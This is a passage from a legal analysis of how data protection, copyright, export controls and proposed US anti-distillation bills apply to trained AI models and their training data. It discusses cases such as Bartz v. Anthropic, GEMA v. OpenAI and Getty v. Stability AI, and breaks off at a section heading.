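Because the model contains personal data, the hospital needs its own legal basis for using it. The posts concern health, so the hospital also needs an exception to the ban on processing special categories of data. The Opinion mentions that ban but does not analyse it. The exception is probably the weakest part of the hospital's case, because one for treating its own patients would not obviously cover strangers on a forum. The sensible course is to stop using the model and demand a retrained one. If the developer had convincing evidence that the model was anonymous, the hospital could keep using it, but the GDPR would still apply to the patient notes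 it puts into the model.

Under the Hamburg view, the 12 posts would make no difference. The HmbBfDI discusses a nearly identical case and attributes the violation to the developer alone. The hospital would still be responsible for its outputs, so a forum user whose diagnosis appeared in someone's discharge letter could ask the hospital to erase it. In Italy, however, a regulator could cite the national data protection code against the hospital, because the EDPB notes that the code bars the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

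### Meta and the Cologne court

The best-known court decision since the Opinion concerned training that had not yet begun. According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, Meta planned to start training its models on 27 May 2025, using public data from adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. A German consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne on 12 May to stop the training, and the court refused on 23 May. Digital Policy Alert's *Cologne Higher Regional Court issued a decision* describes the ruling as a preliminary review that found no breach of the GDPR or of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms.

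According to the law firm Loschelder (2025), Meta relied on legitimate interest, users had until 26 May to object, and the judgment is final. Freshfields (2025), another law firm, called the dismissal convincing and pointed to the right to object and to technical measures that made people in the data harder to identify.

The ruling is useful to a company that, like Meta, plans to train on its own users' public posts after warning them. It is much less useful to a developer that scraped a forum whose members had never heard of the developer. Because Meta had not started training, the application did not raise the question of how unlawful training affects the legal status of a finished model.

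According to press reports cited by Taylor Wessing (2025), Hamburg's authority had meanwhile opened its own urgent proceedings to keep Meta from training on data about people in Germany for at least three months. This is consistent with its view that language models contain no personal data. If that view is right, regulators have to protect people before training starts, because data protection law doesn't apply to the finished model.

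### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The EU may make more training lawful. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* describes a provision recognising AI development as a possible legitimate interest, subject to the necessity and balancing tests and an unconditional right to object. The Council, which represents the member states, resisted at first, and Agence Europe ran the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* in April 2026. On 21 October 2026, however, the Council agreed a negotiating position that includes such a provision.

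None of this is law. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*), and negotiations between the EU institutions will follow. In October, the opposing sides in Parliament were still far from agreement (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*).

The Council's text for a new Article 88bis would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, but readers disagree about whether the balancing test would remain. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) says it would, because the test is part of that legal basis. *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* (2026), by the privacy group noyb, argues that the law would simply assume that a company's interest prevails, and that the safeguards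 in the text only repeat existing duties. Cornelißen's reading fits the reference to the existing legal basis better, but noyb's worry is reasonable, since developers would certainly argue that legislators had already done the balancing for them. If the test remains, a regulator can still demand the developer's written assessment and find the training unlawful if there is none.

Another new article covers *pseudonymised* data, in which codes replace names. The data would no longer count as personal for a recipient that can't identify the people behind the codes. A developer could then buy coded patient records and train on them outside the GDPR, provided it couldn't identify the patients. Whether a developer could identify them is again a technical question, and the Council wants the EDPB to explain what adequate pseudonymisation requires.

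The Council would also allow special categories of data in training sets, but only as residual data that the developer did not set out to collect. A developer that found such data would have to erase it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. For data that can't be erased, the law would in effect regulate the model's outputs instead of its training data. The developer that scraped a patients' forum could hardly use this exception, because such a forum consists of health data. A developer that scraped the general web and picked up a few of the same posts probably could.

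## Models trained on copyrighted works

Posts on a patients' forum are usually both copyrighted and personal, so a developer that scrapes them may face legal claims from the people who wrote them as well as action by a regulator. Lemley and Cooper count more than 100 pending U.S. copyright infringement lawsuits over generative AI, most of them about training.

Suppose a developer downloads a novel from a pirate site, trains a language model on it, and publishes weights from which anyone can recover the first chapter. A court might have to decide whether the developer obtained its copy lawfully, whether it could lawfully train on the novel, and whether the weights are an infringing copy of the chapter. The court could rule for the developer on some of these questions and against it on others.

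### The pirated library in Bartz v. Anthropic

U.S. law allows unauthorised copying that counts as *fair use*. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Copying for a new purpose, which judges call *transformative*, is more likely to be fair use.

Three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in California. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate collections. It later bought millions of printed books, scanned them and destroyed the paper copies. It kept the files from both sources in a permanent library and chose training books from it. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use, because Anthropic used the books to build something that writes new text, and the authors did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their work. He held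 that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because each file replaced a paper copy. But he held that keeping a library of pirated books was not fair use, whether or not Anthropic ever trained on them.

Judge Alsup assumed, as the authors claimed, that the trained models retained compressed copies of their books, and he still found the training to be fair use. By that reasoning, a model could be lawful even if it contained a copy of a novel.

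The pirated library exposed Anthropic to statutory damages of $750 to $150,000 a work, or $360 million to $72 billion for the roughly 480,000 books in the case. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, and to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The settlement did not require it to delete or retrain any model. To share in the money, an author needed a registered book that appeared in one of the two collections. A list of files could show whether a book appeared there, so nobody had to test Claude.

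### Market harm in Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge of the same court, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a suit by the novelist Richard Kadrey and 12 other authors. Meta had also downloaded books from pirate collections to train its Llama models. Alsup had treated the downloading as a separate use that needed its own justification, but Chhabria considered it together with the training. The two judges could therefore disagree on whether the same download was fair use.

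Chhabria also put much more weight on market harm. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), he called market substitution "undoubtedly the single most important" factor and found that the authors had offered no empirical proof of harm. He did not think training was generally lawful, because a model could harm authors by flooding the market with competing books, even if none of those books copied theirs. He thought authors with evidence of this *market dilution* would often win.

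Lemley and Cooper reply that the law does not recognize dilution, because earlier cases treat competition from works that copy nothing as legitimate. Lemley has represented the defendants in both California cases, but the precedents support this argument. If other judges follow Chhabria, a claimant will need sales data as well as proof of what the developer copied.

### The headnotes in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS

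In September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided the first U.S. appeal on AI training, a case between Thomson Reuters and ROSS Intelligence. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write *headnotes*, short summaries of the points of law in a court opinion. ROSS built a rival search engine that answered legal questions with passages from about ten million opinions, which nobody owns. To train it, ROSS hired a contractor to write some 25,000 memos. Each memo paired a legal question with four to six passages, graded from great to irrelevant. The writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes.

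Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held for the court that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use was not fair. ROSS argued that its customers never saw a headnote, but the court replied that training was only an intermediate step and that the finished product helped lawyers find relevant law, as Westlaw does. Brinsa (2026) covers the remaining fair-use factors in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*. ROSS could have written its questions from the free opinions, and the court did not accept convenience as a justification. The 2,243 headnotes in dispute are about one in 12,500 of Westlaw's 28 million, but each is a complete work, and ROSS was selling a substitute in Westlaw's market.

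The proof of copying came from the training data. ROSS's expert identified 2,830 headnotes whose text closely resembled the memo questions but differed from the underlying opinions. The trial judge compared the texts and concluded that no reasonable juror could deny that 2,243 of those headnotes had been copied. On appeal, ROSS did not dispute that it was responsible for its contractors' copying.

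The ruling has limits. ROSS's program generated no text, and the company openly advertised it as an alternative to Westlaw. The court described the dispute as an ordinary copyright case and left open whether copyright protects a headnote that repeats a judge's words exactly. Madigan (2026), writing for a rightsholders' group in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, argues that the ruling threatens chatbot developers. On the opposing side, Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of *merger*, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. Madigan's warning is convincing for a chatbot trained on headnotes and sold for legal research, but less so for a general chatbot trained on novels, because the general chatbot's purpose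 differs more from that of its training data.

### Europe's exception for text and data mining

EU copyright law has a list of specific exceptions rather than a general fair-use defence. Developers rely on the exception for *text and data mining*, the automated analysis of digital text and data to find information such as patterns and trends. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to them and the rightsholder has not opted out. For works online, the opt-out must be in a machine-readable form, such as an instruction to web crawlers in a site's robots.txt file. Miners may keep their copies only as long as the mining requires. Research organisations have a separate exception with no opt-out.

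Whether the exception applies therefore depends partly on when the developer copied the work. If a newspaper adds a valid opt-out on 1 March, a developer could still rely on the exception for articles it copied in February, but not for those it copied in April. Proof that an article was in the training data would not show when the developer copied it.

In the Meta-funded policy brief *The Battle for Data*, Biga (2026) calls the opt-out balanced but says it will work only with clear criteria for a valid reservation, which in practice means standard machine-readable formats. Even with standard formats, a publisher cannot put an instruction on a stranger's blog that has reposted its article.

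The EU's Court of Justice has not yet decided whether the exception covers the training of generative models. The question is before the Court in *Like Company v. Google*, in which a Hungarian publisher claims that Google trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles and reproduced them in chatbot answers. In an opinion published on 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar, an adviser whose opinions do not bind the Court, recommended that it not answer the questions about training (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). He found no indication that the articles were in Gemini's training data, and said that in any case the special right of press publishers covers only "online use", which does not include training.

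Szpunar discussed training anyway, but warned that some of his views on it were provisional. He accepted that training involves copying works. According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), he concluded that the mining exception usually permits this copying, provided the developer does not collect works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. He also saw no reason in the *three-step test* to read the exception more narrowly. That test limits copyright exceptions to special cases that neither conflict with a work's normal exploitation nor unreasonably harm its owner. If the Court agrees, disputes in Europe will mostly concern how the developer got the text and whether the owner had opted out.

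The rest of the opinion concerns chatbots that fetch articles while answering a question. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), this can infringe if the chatbot gets past a paywall or if its answer lets readers skip the article. Infringement claims on these grounds depend on what the chatbot does and can succeed even if no article was in the training data.

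### Song lyrics in the weights

A model can contain a copy of a work even if training on that work was lawful. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled on a claim by GEMA, the German music-rights society, that OpenAI's models contained copyrighted song lyrics. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that both sides agreed OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. Very simple prompts, such as asking for a song's refrain, produced them, and the texts were too long and complex for coincidence. OpenAI objected that GEMA had not identified any particular data in the model that held a lyric, but the court did not require this. It held that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the weights, regardless of how memorisation works in detail.

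The court refused to apply the mining exception. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, it reasoned that a lyric remaining in a finished model no longer serves any analysis. On this account, a developer infringes only where the model memorises a work. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, gives a broader account, in which the exception covers preparing the training data but not training itself. If so, the exception would be nearly useless for AI, and the ruling would directly contradict Szpunar's opinion.

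PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025) reports that GEMA largely won an injunction, disclosure and damages. The ruling is under appeal. Wyczik's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* argues that the court mistook an accidental by-product of training for copying and undermined the exception's purpose. The point about purpose is fair, since a developer gains little from a model that reproduces refrains. But copyright infringement does not normally depend on intent, and someone who can get a whole lyric by asking for it has little need for a licensed copy.

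### Getty v. Stability AI

A week before the Munich decision, the English High Court reached the opposite result for Stable Diffusion. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*, Getty had dropped its claim over the training itself, which left a claim for *secondary infringement*. This covers importing or dealing in an article that the defendant knows or has reason to believe is an "infringing copy".

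Justice Joanna Smith held that the finished model could not be an infringing copy because it "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). The model's size makes this plausible for most of the images. Lemley and Cooper quote a former chief executive of Stability AI as saying that the company had reduced two billion images to a file of two to four gigabytes. That averages at most two bytes per image, far too little to store one, but the average does not rule out that the model memorised a few images well.

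The ruling conflicts with the Munich decision less than it seems. Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy because making them in the United Kingdom *would have* infringed its copyright. As Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out, Getty never claimed that the model stored its pictures. So the English judge had no evidence of memorised pictures to compare with GEMA's lyrics. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal, and the Court of Appeal heard the case in November 2026. If Getty's reading prevails, an English claimant won't have to show that anything remains in the weights.

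### Copies that are easy to extract

U.S. courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it memorised. Under the Copyright Act, a copy is a material object in which a work is *fixed*, meaning stored stably enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it. Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will find a work fixed in a model only if the work is easy to extract from it.

They argue, by analogy with more familiar technology, that whether a model is a copy of a work depends on how much of the work the user must supply. A compressed photograph is a copy even though the file looks nothing like the picture and has lost some detail. Microsoft Word can display every line of *Hamlet*, but it is not a copy of the play, because a user has to type the text in first.

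By this test, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of the first Harry Potter book, because Lemley, Cooper and their colleagues got the model to generate nearly all of it from a short snippet of the opening. They could not extract Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* from the same model, although it was in the training data, so the model apparently contains no copy of that book in the legal sense.

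Works that a model reproduces only once in about 1,000 attempts are harder to classify. Lemley and Cooper lean towards finding that the model contains no copy of them. Nobody would say that the other 999 outputs were already stored in the model, so it seems odd to say it of the one that infringes. They concede that this argument weakens if each of the other outputs had a chance of, say, 1 in 100 million. The memorised text would then be 100,000 times as likely as any of the others, which suggests that the model has retained something specific.

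If a model contains a copy of a copyrighted work, it infringes even if nobody ever prompts for that work, unless a defence such as fair use applies. Everyone who downloads the weights makes another copy. A company that publishes its weights could therefore owe more in damages than one that keeps them on its own servers. Lemley and Cooper consider this bad policy and would prefer liability to depend only on a model's outputs.

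*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) objects that extraction doesn't establish that the model contains a copy. It compares extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where a separate system turns faint signals into an image. Lemley and Cooper seem right to reply that the model generates the extracted text itself, without a separate system, and that a properly designed test can rule out the prompt as the source.

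A better objection comes from Cooper's earlier work with Grimmelmann. Software can be set to pick a model's next word more or less randomly, and Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that this setting changes how often memorised text appears but not how much of it is in the model. If the text is there, it is hard to see why the effort needed to extract it should decide whether a copy exists. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights in January, when no known method can recover a certain novel from them, and in June a researcher finds a method that recovers it at the first attempt. Under Lemley and Cooper's test, the weights become a copy in June, although they have not changed.

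Lemley and Cooper accept that the answer will vary with the state of extraction research. A court could reduce this problem by asking how easy extraction was when the defendant made or distributed the weights, but the claimant would then have to establish which extraction methods existed at that time. Even so, their prediction is plausible, because a judge can watch a model output a chapter in court, while no expert can yet identify the weights that store it. The Munich court also relied on how easily the model produced the lyrics.

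### Training abroad

Copyright law applies country by country, so whether training infringes can depend on where it takes place. Britain's exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, so a company that trains a commercial model in London without licences may infringe. The same training might be fair use in California, and in Paris it might be lawful unless the owners had opted out. Under the High Court's ruling in *Getty*, the company can train in California and then offer the model in Britain.

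A win for Getty on appeal would narrow this gap. Courts could then treat a model as an infringing copy even if its developer trained it overseas, according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. But Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that only someone who downloads the weights brings them into the country. The weights behind a web service stay on foreign servers, so a developer might escape liability by offering the model only through a website.

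The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for detecting and respecting opt-outs from text and data mining. According to a recital in the Act's explanatory introduction, this duty applies wherever the model was trained, so that no provider gains an advantage from laxer rules abroad. Providers of open models have the same duty. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

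The duty is easier to defend as a condition of market access than as a rule about copying in California, where EU copyright law does not apply. A recital cannot create an obligation by itself, and the binding text requires only a policy, so a provider whose crawler missed one newspaper's opt-out has not clearly breached the duty. A breach also would not make training done outside the EU an infringement or entitle the newspaper to damages under the Act.

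### What a claimant has to prove

Claimants have so far seldom needed a statistical test to show that a work was in the training data. ROSS's own memos showed its copying, and OpenAI conceded that it had trained on the lyrics. Like Company had no comparable evidence. A French bill would help claimants who lack such evidence by presuming that their works were used.

| Claim | What the claimant has to prove about the data |
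|---|---|
| U.S., unlawful acquisition (*Bartz*) | The developer downloaded or kept an unauthorised copy. Training on it is not necessary. |
| U.S., unlawful training | The developer copied protected text for training. The developer must then justify fair use, and the claimant needs evidence of market harm in reply. |
| EU, unlawful training | The developer copied the work in a member state. If it relies on the mining exception, the dispute moves to its access and to any opt-out in force at the time. |
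| Germany, model as copy (*GEMA*) | The model reproduces the work, and coincidence cannot explain it. The claimant need not locate the work in the weights. |
| U.S., model as copy (Lemley and Cooper's prediction) | The work is straightforward to extract from this particular model. |
| UK, unlawful training | The developer copied the work in the United Kingdom. |
| UK, imported model | On the High Court's reading, the weights store a copy. On Getty's, the training would have infringed if it had taken place in the United Kingdom. |
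| EU AI Act, copyright policy | Nothing about a particular work. The Commission enforces the duty and looks at the provider's policy. |

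## Export controls, sanctions and training inputs

*Export controls* require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad, and *sanctions* restrict dealings with named people or companies. Both serve national security, so they can restrict a model because of inputs in which no individual has any rights. Data protection and copyright law, by contrast, protect particular people, such as the patient who wrote a forum post or the author of a novel. U.S. officials have used or proposed export controls and sanctions for computation, chips, data and the outputs of other models.

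### The amount of computation

The U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security created an export control on model weights in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule required a licence to export the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations to any country, unless the developer had published them. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the bureau considered computation a reasonable proxy for performance. A private model built on a published one needed a licence only if its developer had added more than a set amount of training.

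A common estimate is that training a language model takes six operations per weight for each token. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 40 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is over the threshold. With 30 trillion tokens it takes 9 × 10^25, which is under. An inspector would have needed the size of the model and the number of tokens, but not the text itself.

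The rule also covered weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with U.S. technology or equipment, as King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains. A developer that trained a private model in Dubai on such chips could have needed a U.S. licence to export it from the UAE, even if no American had worked on it.

The bureau never enforced these provisions. In May 2025, days before the rule was due to take effect, it announced that it would rescind the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. It did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, when it removed the control on weights.

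An earlier measure, Executive Order 14110, made a reporting duty depend on the kind of training data. The order, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

The order did not define "primarily". Suppose a developer trained once on 6 trillion tokens of DNA and three times on 4 trillion tokens of text. DNA made up 60% of the dataset but only a third of the tokens processed during training, so the developer could have argued that the lower threshold did not apply. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

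### The chips used for training

U.S. export controls can apply to foreign goods that are the direct product of U.S. technology or equipment, which includes most advanced chips, wherever they are made. In May 2025 the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using advanced Chinese chips, including certain Huawei Ascend models, risked violating these controls. The legal theory is that the manufacturers probably used U.S. technology without the required licence, and that nobody may knowingly use goods produced in violation of the rules. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports that penalties can include imprisonment. The bureau also warned companies against letting Chinese developers train models on U.S. chips without authorisation.

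These warnings concern the people who supply or run the chips. It is less clear that a violation involving a chip makes the weights trained on it unlawful. The argument that it does is much weaker without the 2025 rule, which would have treated some weights as products of the chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) restricts who can receive model weights trained on certain exported chips. Under the rule, applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China can receive case-by-case review instead of a presumption of refusal. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will transfer weights trained on those chips to users not disclosed in the licence application, unless the bureau authorises the transfer.

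Suppose a cloud company in Shanghai buys H200s under such a licence, and a customer trains a model on them and wants to publish the weights. Publication would appear to breach the condition, because anyone could then download the weights. The condition would not cover an identical model trained on other chips. The best evidence of which chips were used would be the cloud company's training records. The exporter would have to rely on a foreign buyer's promise about what its customers will do with the weights.

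Chinese developers can also rent U.S. chips in other countries. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had already confirmed that exporting advanced chips for a company headquartered in China requires a licence wherever the company operates. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, extends the requirement to chips that a data centre abroad will use to remotely serve customers headquartered in Macau or any country under a U.S. arms embargo, including China.

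Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of *total processing performance*, summed across linked data centres. A chip's rating is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. The January rule covers chips rated below 21,000, so at least 572 of them are needed to exceed the threshold. With 8-bit values, 12 million units correspond to 1.5 × 10^18 operations per second. A data centre running continuously at that speed would need about 770 days to perform 10^26 operations, so the new rule applies to far smaller projects than the old control on weights did.

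The bureau wants to make it harder for these companies to train advanced models on U.S. chips, but the licence requirement depends on how much computing power they can use, whether or not they train anything with it. An exception covers commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops. The exporter must also know about the prohibited use, and data centres must investigate who owns their customers. Contracts, ownership records and chip counts could therefore prove a violation without anyone examining a model.

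### Selling data to Chinese developers

Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has barred U.S. companies from selling bulk sensitive data about Americans to buyers linked to China, Russia or four other countries. "Bulk" means, for example, genomic data on more than 100 people or health data on more than 10,000, and the rule applies even if the names are removed. In one of the rule's examples, a U.S. subsidiary knowingly licenses to its Chinese parent a chatbot that was trained on Americans' health data and can reproduce the data when prompted. The licence counts as a prohibited sale of data. Whether a company may license a model can therefore depend on what the model has memorised.

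Much of the data developers pay for contains no personal information, so this rule would not apply if an American company wrote 50,000 programming exercises with graded solutions and sold them to a laboratory in Beijing. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China found in a joint report that American firms are helping supply the data that trains Chinese models.

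Restricting chips while allowing the sale of exercises used to train models seems inconsistent. But a ban on selling "training data" could apply to an ordinary textbook, and it would be harder to enforce than chip controls because data is much easier to copy and resell through a third country. A licence requirement for datasets made to order would be more workable, because the seller knows the buyer and usually the purpose.

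### The White House memorandum on distillation

Supporters of new legislation see distillation as a way around the chip controls, because a developer that trains on another model's answers needs less computation of its own. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, calls this a loophole in the export controls.

In a memorandum issued on 23 April 2026, NSTM-4, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil leading U.S. models. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes the office's claim that the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), the office acknowledged that the resulting models do not match the originals'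 full capabilities, but warned that distillation lets developers remove safeguards.

The memorandum commits the government to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable, but it creates no offence and imposes no penalty. Later, in July, a White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its own Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*).

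### What the two bills would do

The U.S. House's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) and the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (BLADE Act) would add penalties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended H.R. 8283 before approving it; the provisions below are from the bill as introduced.

Both bills protect *closed-source* models, whose American owners keep the weights private and offer access only on their own terms. A "model extraction attack" means extracting such a model's capabilities without authorisation in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The extraction must also meet at least one of three conditions:

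- it gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- it uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- it breaches terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs to build another model

A laboratory in Shenzhen that harvests answers through 20,000 fake accounts meets all three. A laboratory in Toronto that uses one paid account in its own name and trains a small model on 5,000 answers against the owner's terms meets the third. The Toronto laboratory could also be penalised, because both bills apply to any foreign person who carries out an attack, whether or not that person is linked to China, Russia or another designated country.

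The government may infer the purpose of the extraction from its volume and pattern, its focus on particular capabilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, or its timing relative to the development of another model. It doesn't have to show that anyone finished training a model on the answers. The American company's account records could be enough. Tests for traces of distillation in the suspect model might strengthen the case, but neither bill requires them.

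| | H.R. 8283, as introduced | BLADE Act |
|---|---|---|
| First assessment of who the attackers are | State Department, within 180 days | Commerce Department, within 180 days |
| Public list of attackers | Yes, published for up to five years | Yes, with no stated limit |
| Entity List, which makes exports to a company subject to licence | A committee votes on whether to add the company | Commerce must add every attacker and account broker it identifies |
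| Freezing of property under U.S. control | The President may order it | The President must order it |
| Waiver | None needed for the freeze | The President may waive either penalty after certifying to Congress that this is in the national interest |

Read literally, H.R. 8283 requires a vote only on attackers identified after the first assessment is complete. The assessment is due after 180 days and the vote after 210, so if officials take the full time allowed, the required vote will cover about 30 days of new findings. The Commerce Department could still use its existing powers against earlier attackers.

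*Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, 2026) describes the BLADE Act as authorising penalties, but the Act's text makes them mandatory. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (Just Security), written before the BLADE Act, supports the discretion over penalties in H.R. 8283 because it lets the President offer not to impose them if a laboratory stops the distillation. A mandatory penalty would remove that bargaining power, though the BLADE Act's waiver restores some of it. The argument for a mandatory penalty is that an administration eager for a trade deal might otherwise never act.

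Neither bill is known to have become law. The committee approved H.R. 8283 by 43 votes to 0 in April 2026. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. GovInfo's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on the BLADE Act after its referral to the Senate Banking Committee on 5 August. Bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a milder bipartisan bill from October, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop guidance on these attacks.

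### Who bears the penalty

Both bills penalize the company that extracted the outputs, brokers who supplied the accounts, and some companies under common ownership. Neither bill bans the resulting model or requires anyone to delete it.

Suppose a Chinese laboratory distils an American model, publishes the distilled weights, and also trains a weather model on its own measurements. Sanctions would restrict American dealings with the laboratory over both models, although only one involved distillation. If an unrelated company in Singapore fine-tuned the distilled weights and sold the result, neither bill would penalise that company, even though its product contained the extracted capabilities.

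American users could still be affected. Just Security warns that freezing a laboratory's property would disrupt payments, hosting and licensing, and create difficult legal problems for American companies with products based on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. A firm that already runs the weights on its own servers pays the laboratory nothing, but it relies on a licence in which the laboratory may have a property interest. The sanctions statute exempts "informational materials", but it is unsettled whether weights qualify. Without clear guidance, a cautious firm would probably stop using the model.

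The House committees spent seven months investigating such use, using documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. They found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used in the American economy. They also found that much of this use is hard to track, because anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. A firm might therefore be unable to tell whether its software depends on a sanctioned laboratory's model.

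The committees also concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Outsiders cannot check all the evidence for this conclusion, because the committees received classified briefings and their report has a classified annex. Just Security was more cautious in the spring, noting that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory.

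### Objections to the bills

The third condition for an attack depends on a private contract. According to *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), critics of H.R. 8283 object that terms of service differ between companies and can change often, which makes them a poor basis for federal sanctions. If an AI company added a ban on training to its terms on 1 March, a foreign customer's work that was lawful in February could become a sanctionable attack if the customer continued it in March.

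Supporters can reply that the ban must be specific, and that both bills exclude training that complies with the owner's terms and describe it as legitimate research. This protects people who have permission, but it does not explain why breaking a contract should lead to a freeze on property when it normally leads to a claim for damages. The AI company whose terms were broken might also be defending its own unlicensed training on novels as fair use. The two positions are compatible, since one concerns copyright and the other a contract, but together they make it harder to justify government penalties for breaking the contract.

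Critics also say the bills require too little evidence for a public listing. Officials could rely on disclosures from AI companies, which are both the alleged victims and the competitors of the accused, and neither bill provides for a hearing before listing or sets a standard of proof. Just Security replies that regular assessments and reports to Congress would put on record what officials now decide largely in private. That would be an improvement, but both bills forbid publishing confidential information on the list without its owner's permission, and the account records a listed laboratory would need to contest the finding are likely to be confidential. The critics reasonably propose that every listing come with a public summary of the evidence, which officials could write without revealing how a company detects fake accounts.

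Distillation is also a standard research technique. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) accepts that existing laws are probably inadequate against large, state-linked campaigns, but recommends changes so that H.R. 8283 doesn't discourage legitimate research. American researchers face little direct risk, because the penalties apply to foreign persons. A researcher in Zurich who trains a program to recognise dangerous chatbot answers, using answers collected against the chatbot owner's terms, has less protection. Officials would be unlikely to pursue that researcher under H.R. 8283, but if they identified an attack under the BLADE Act, they would have to impose the penalties or obtain a presidential waiver.

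Critics propose limiting the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. That would exclude the laboratory in Toronto and the researcher in Zurich but still cover the 20,000 fake accounts. It would also miss a laboratory that paid hundreds of real customers to collect answers through their own accounts, unless the definition of fraud included lending an account to someone the model's owner has barred.

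## Who has to prove what a model was trained on

Under the American distillation bills, officials could rely on an AI company's own account records. An author who suspects that a developer trained on their book has no comparable records, because the developer holds the evidence. The outcome therefore often depends on who has the burden of proof.

Suppose a French novelist asks a chatbot for a ghost story. The story includes a village name she invented for her 2019 novel and two details of its plot, but none of her sentences. The developer denies training on the book. It can identify the sources of 70% of the training text from its logs, and the novel is not among them, but it has lost the logs for the other 30%. The chatbot may have learned the village name from the novel or from reviews of it.

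### The default rule

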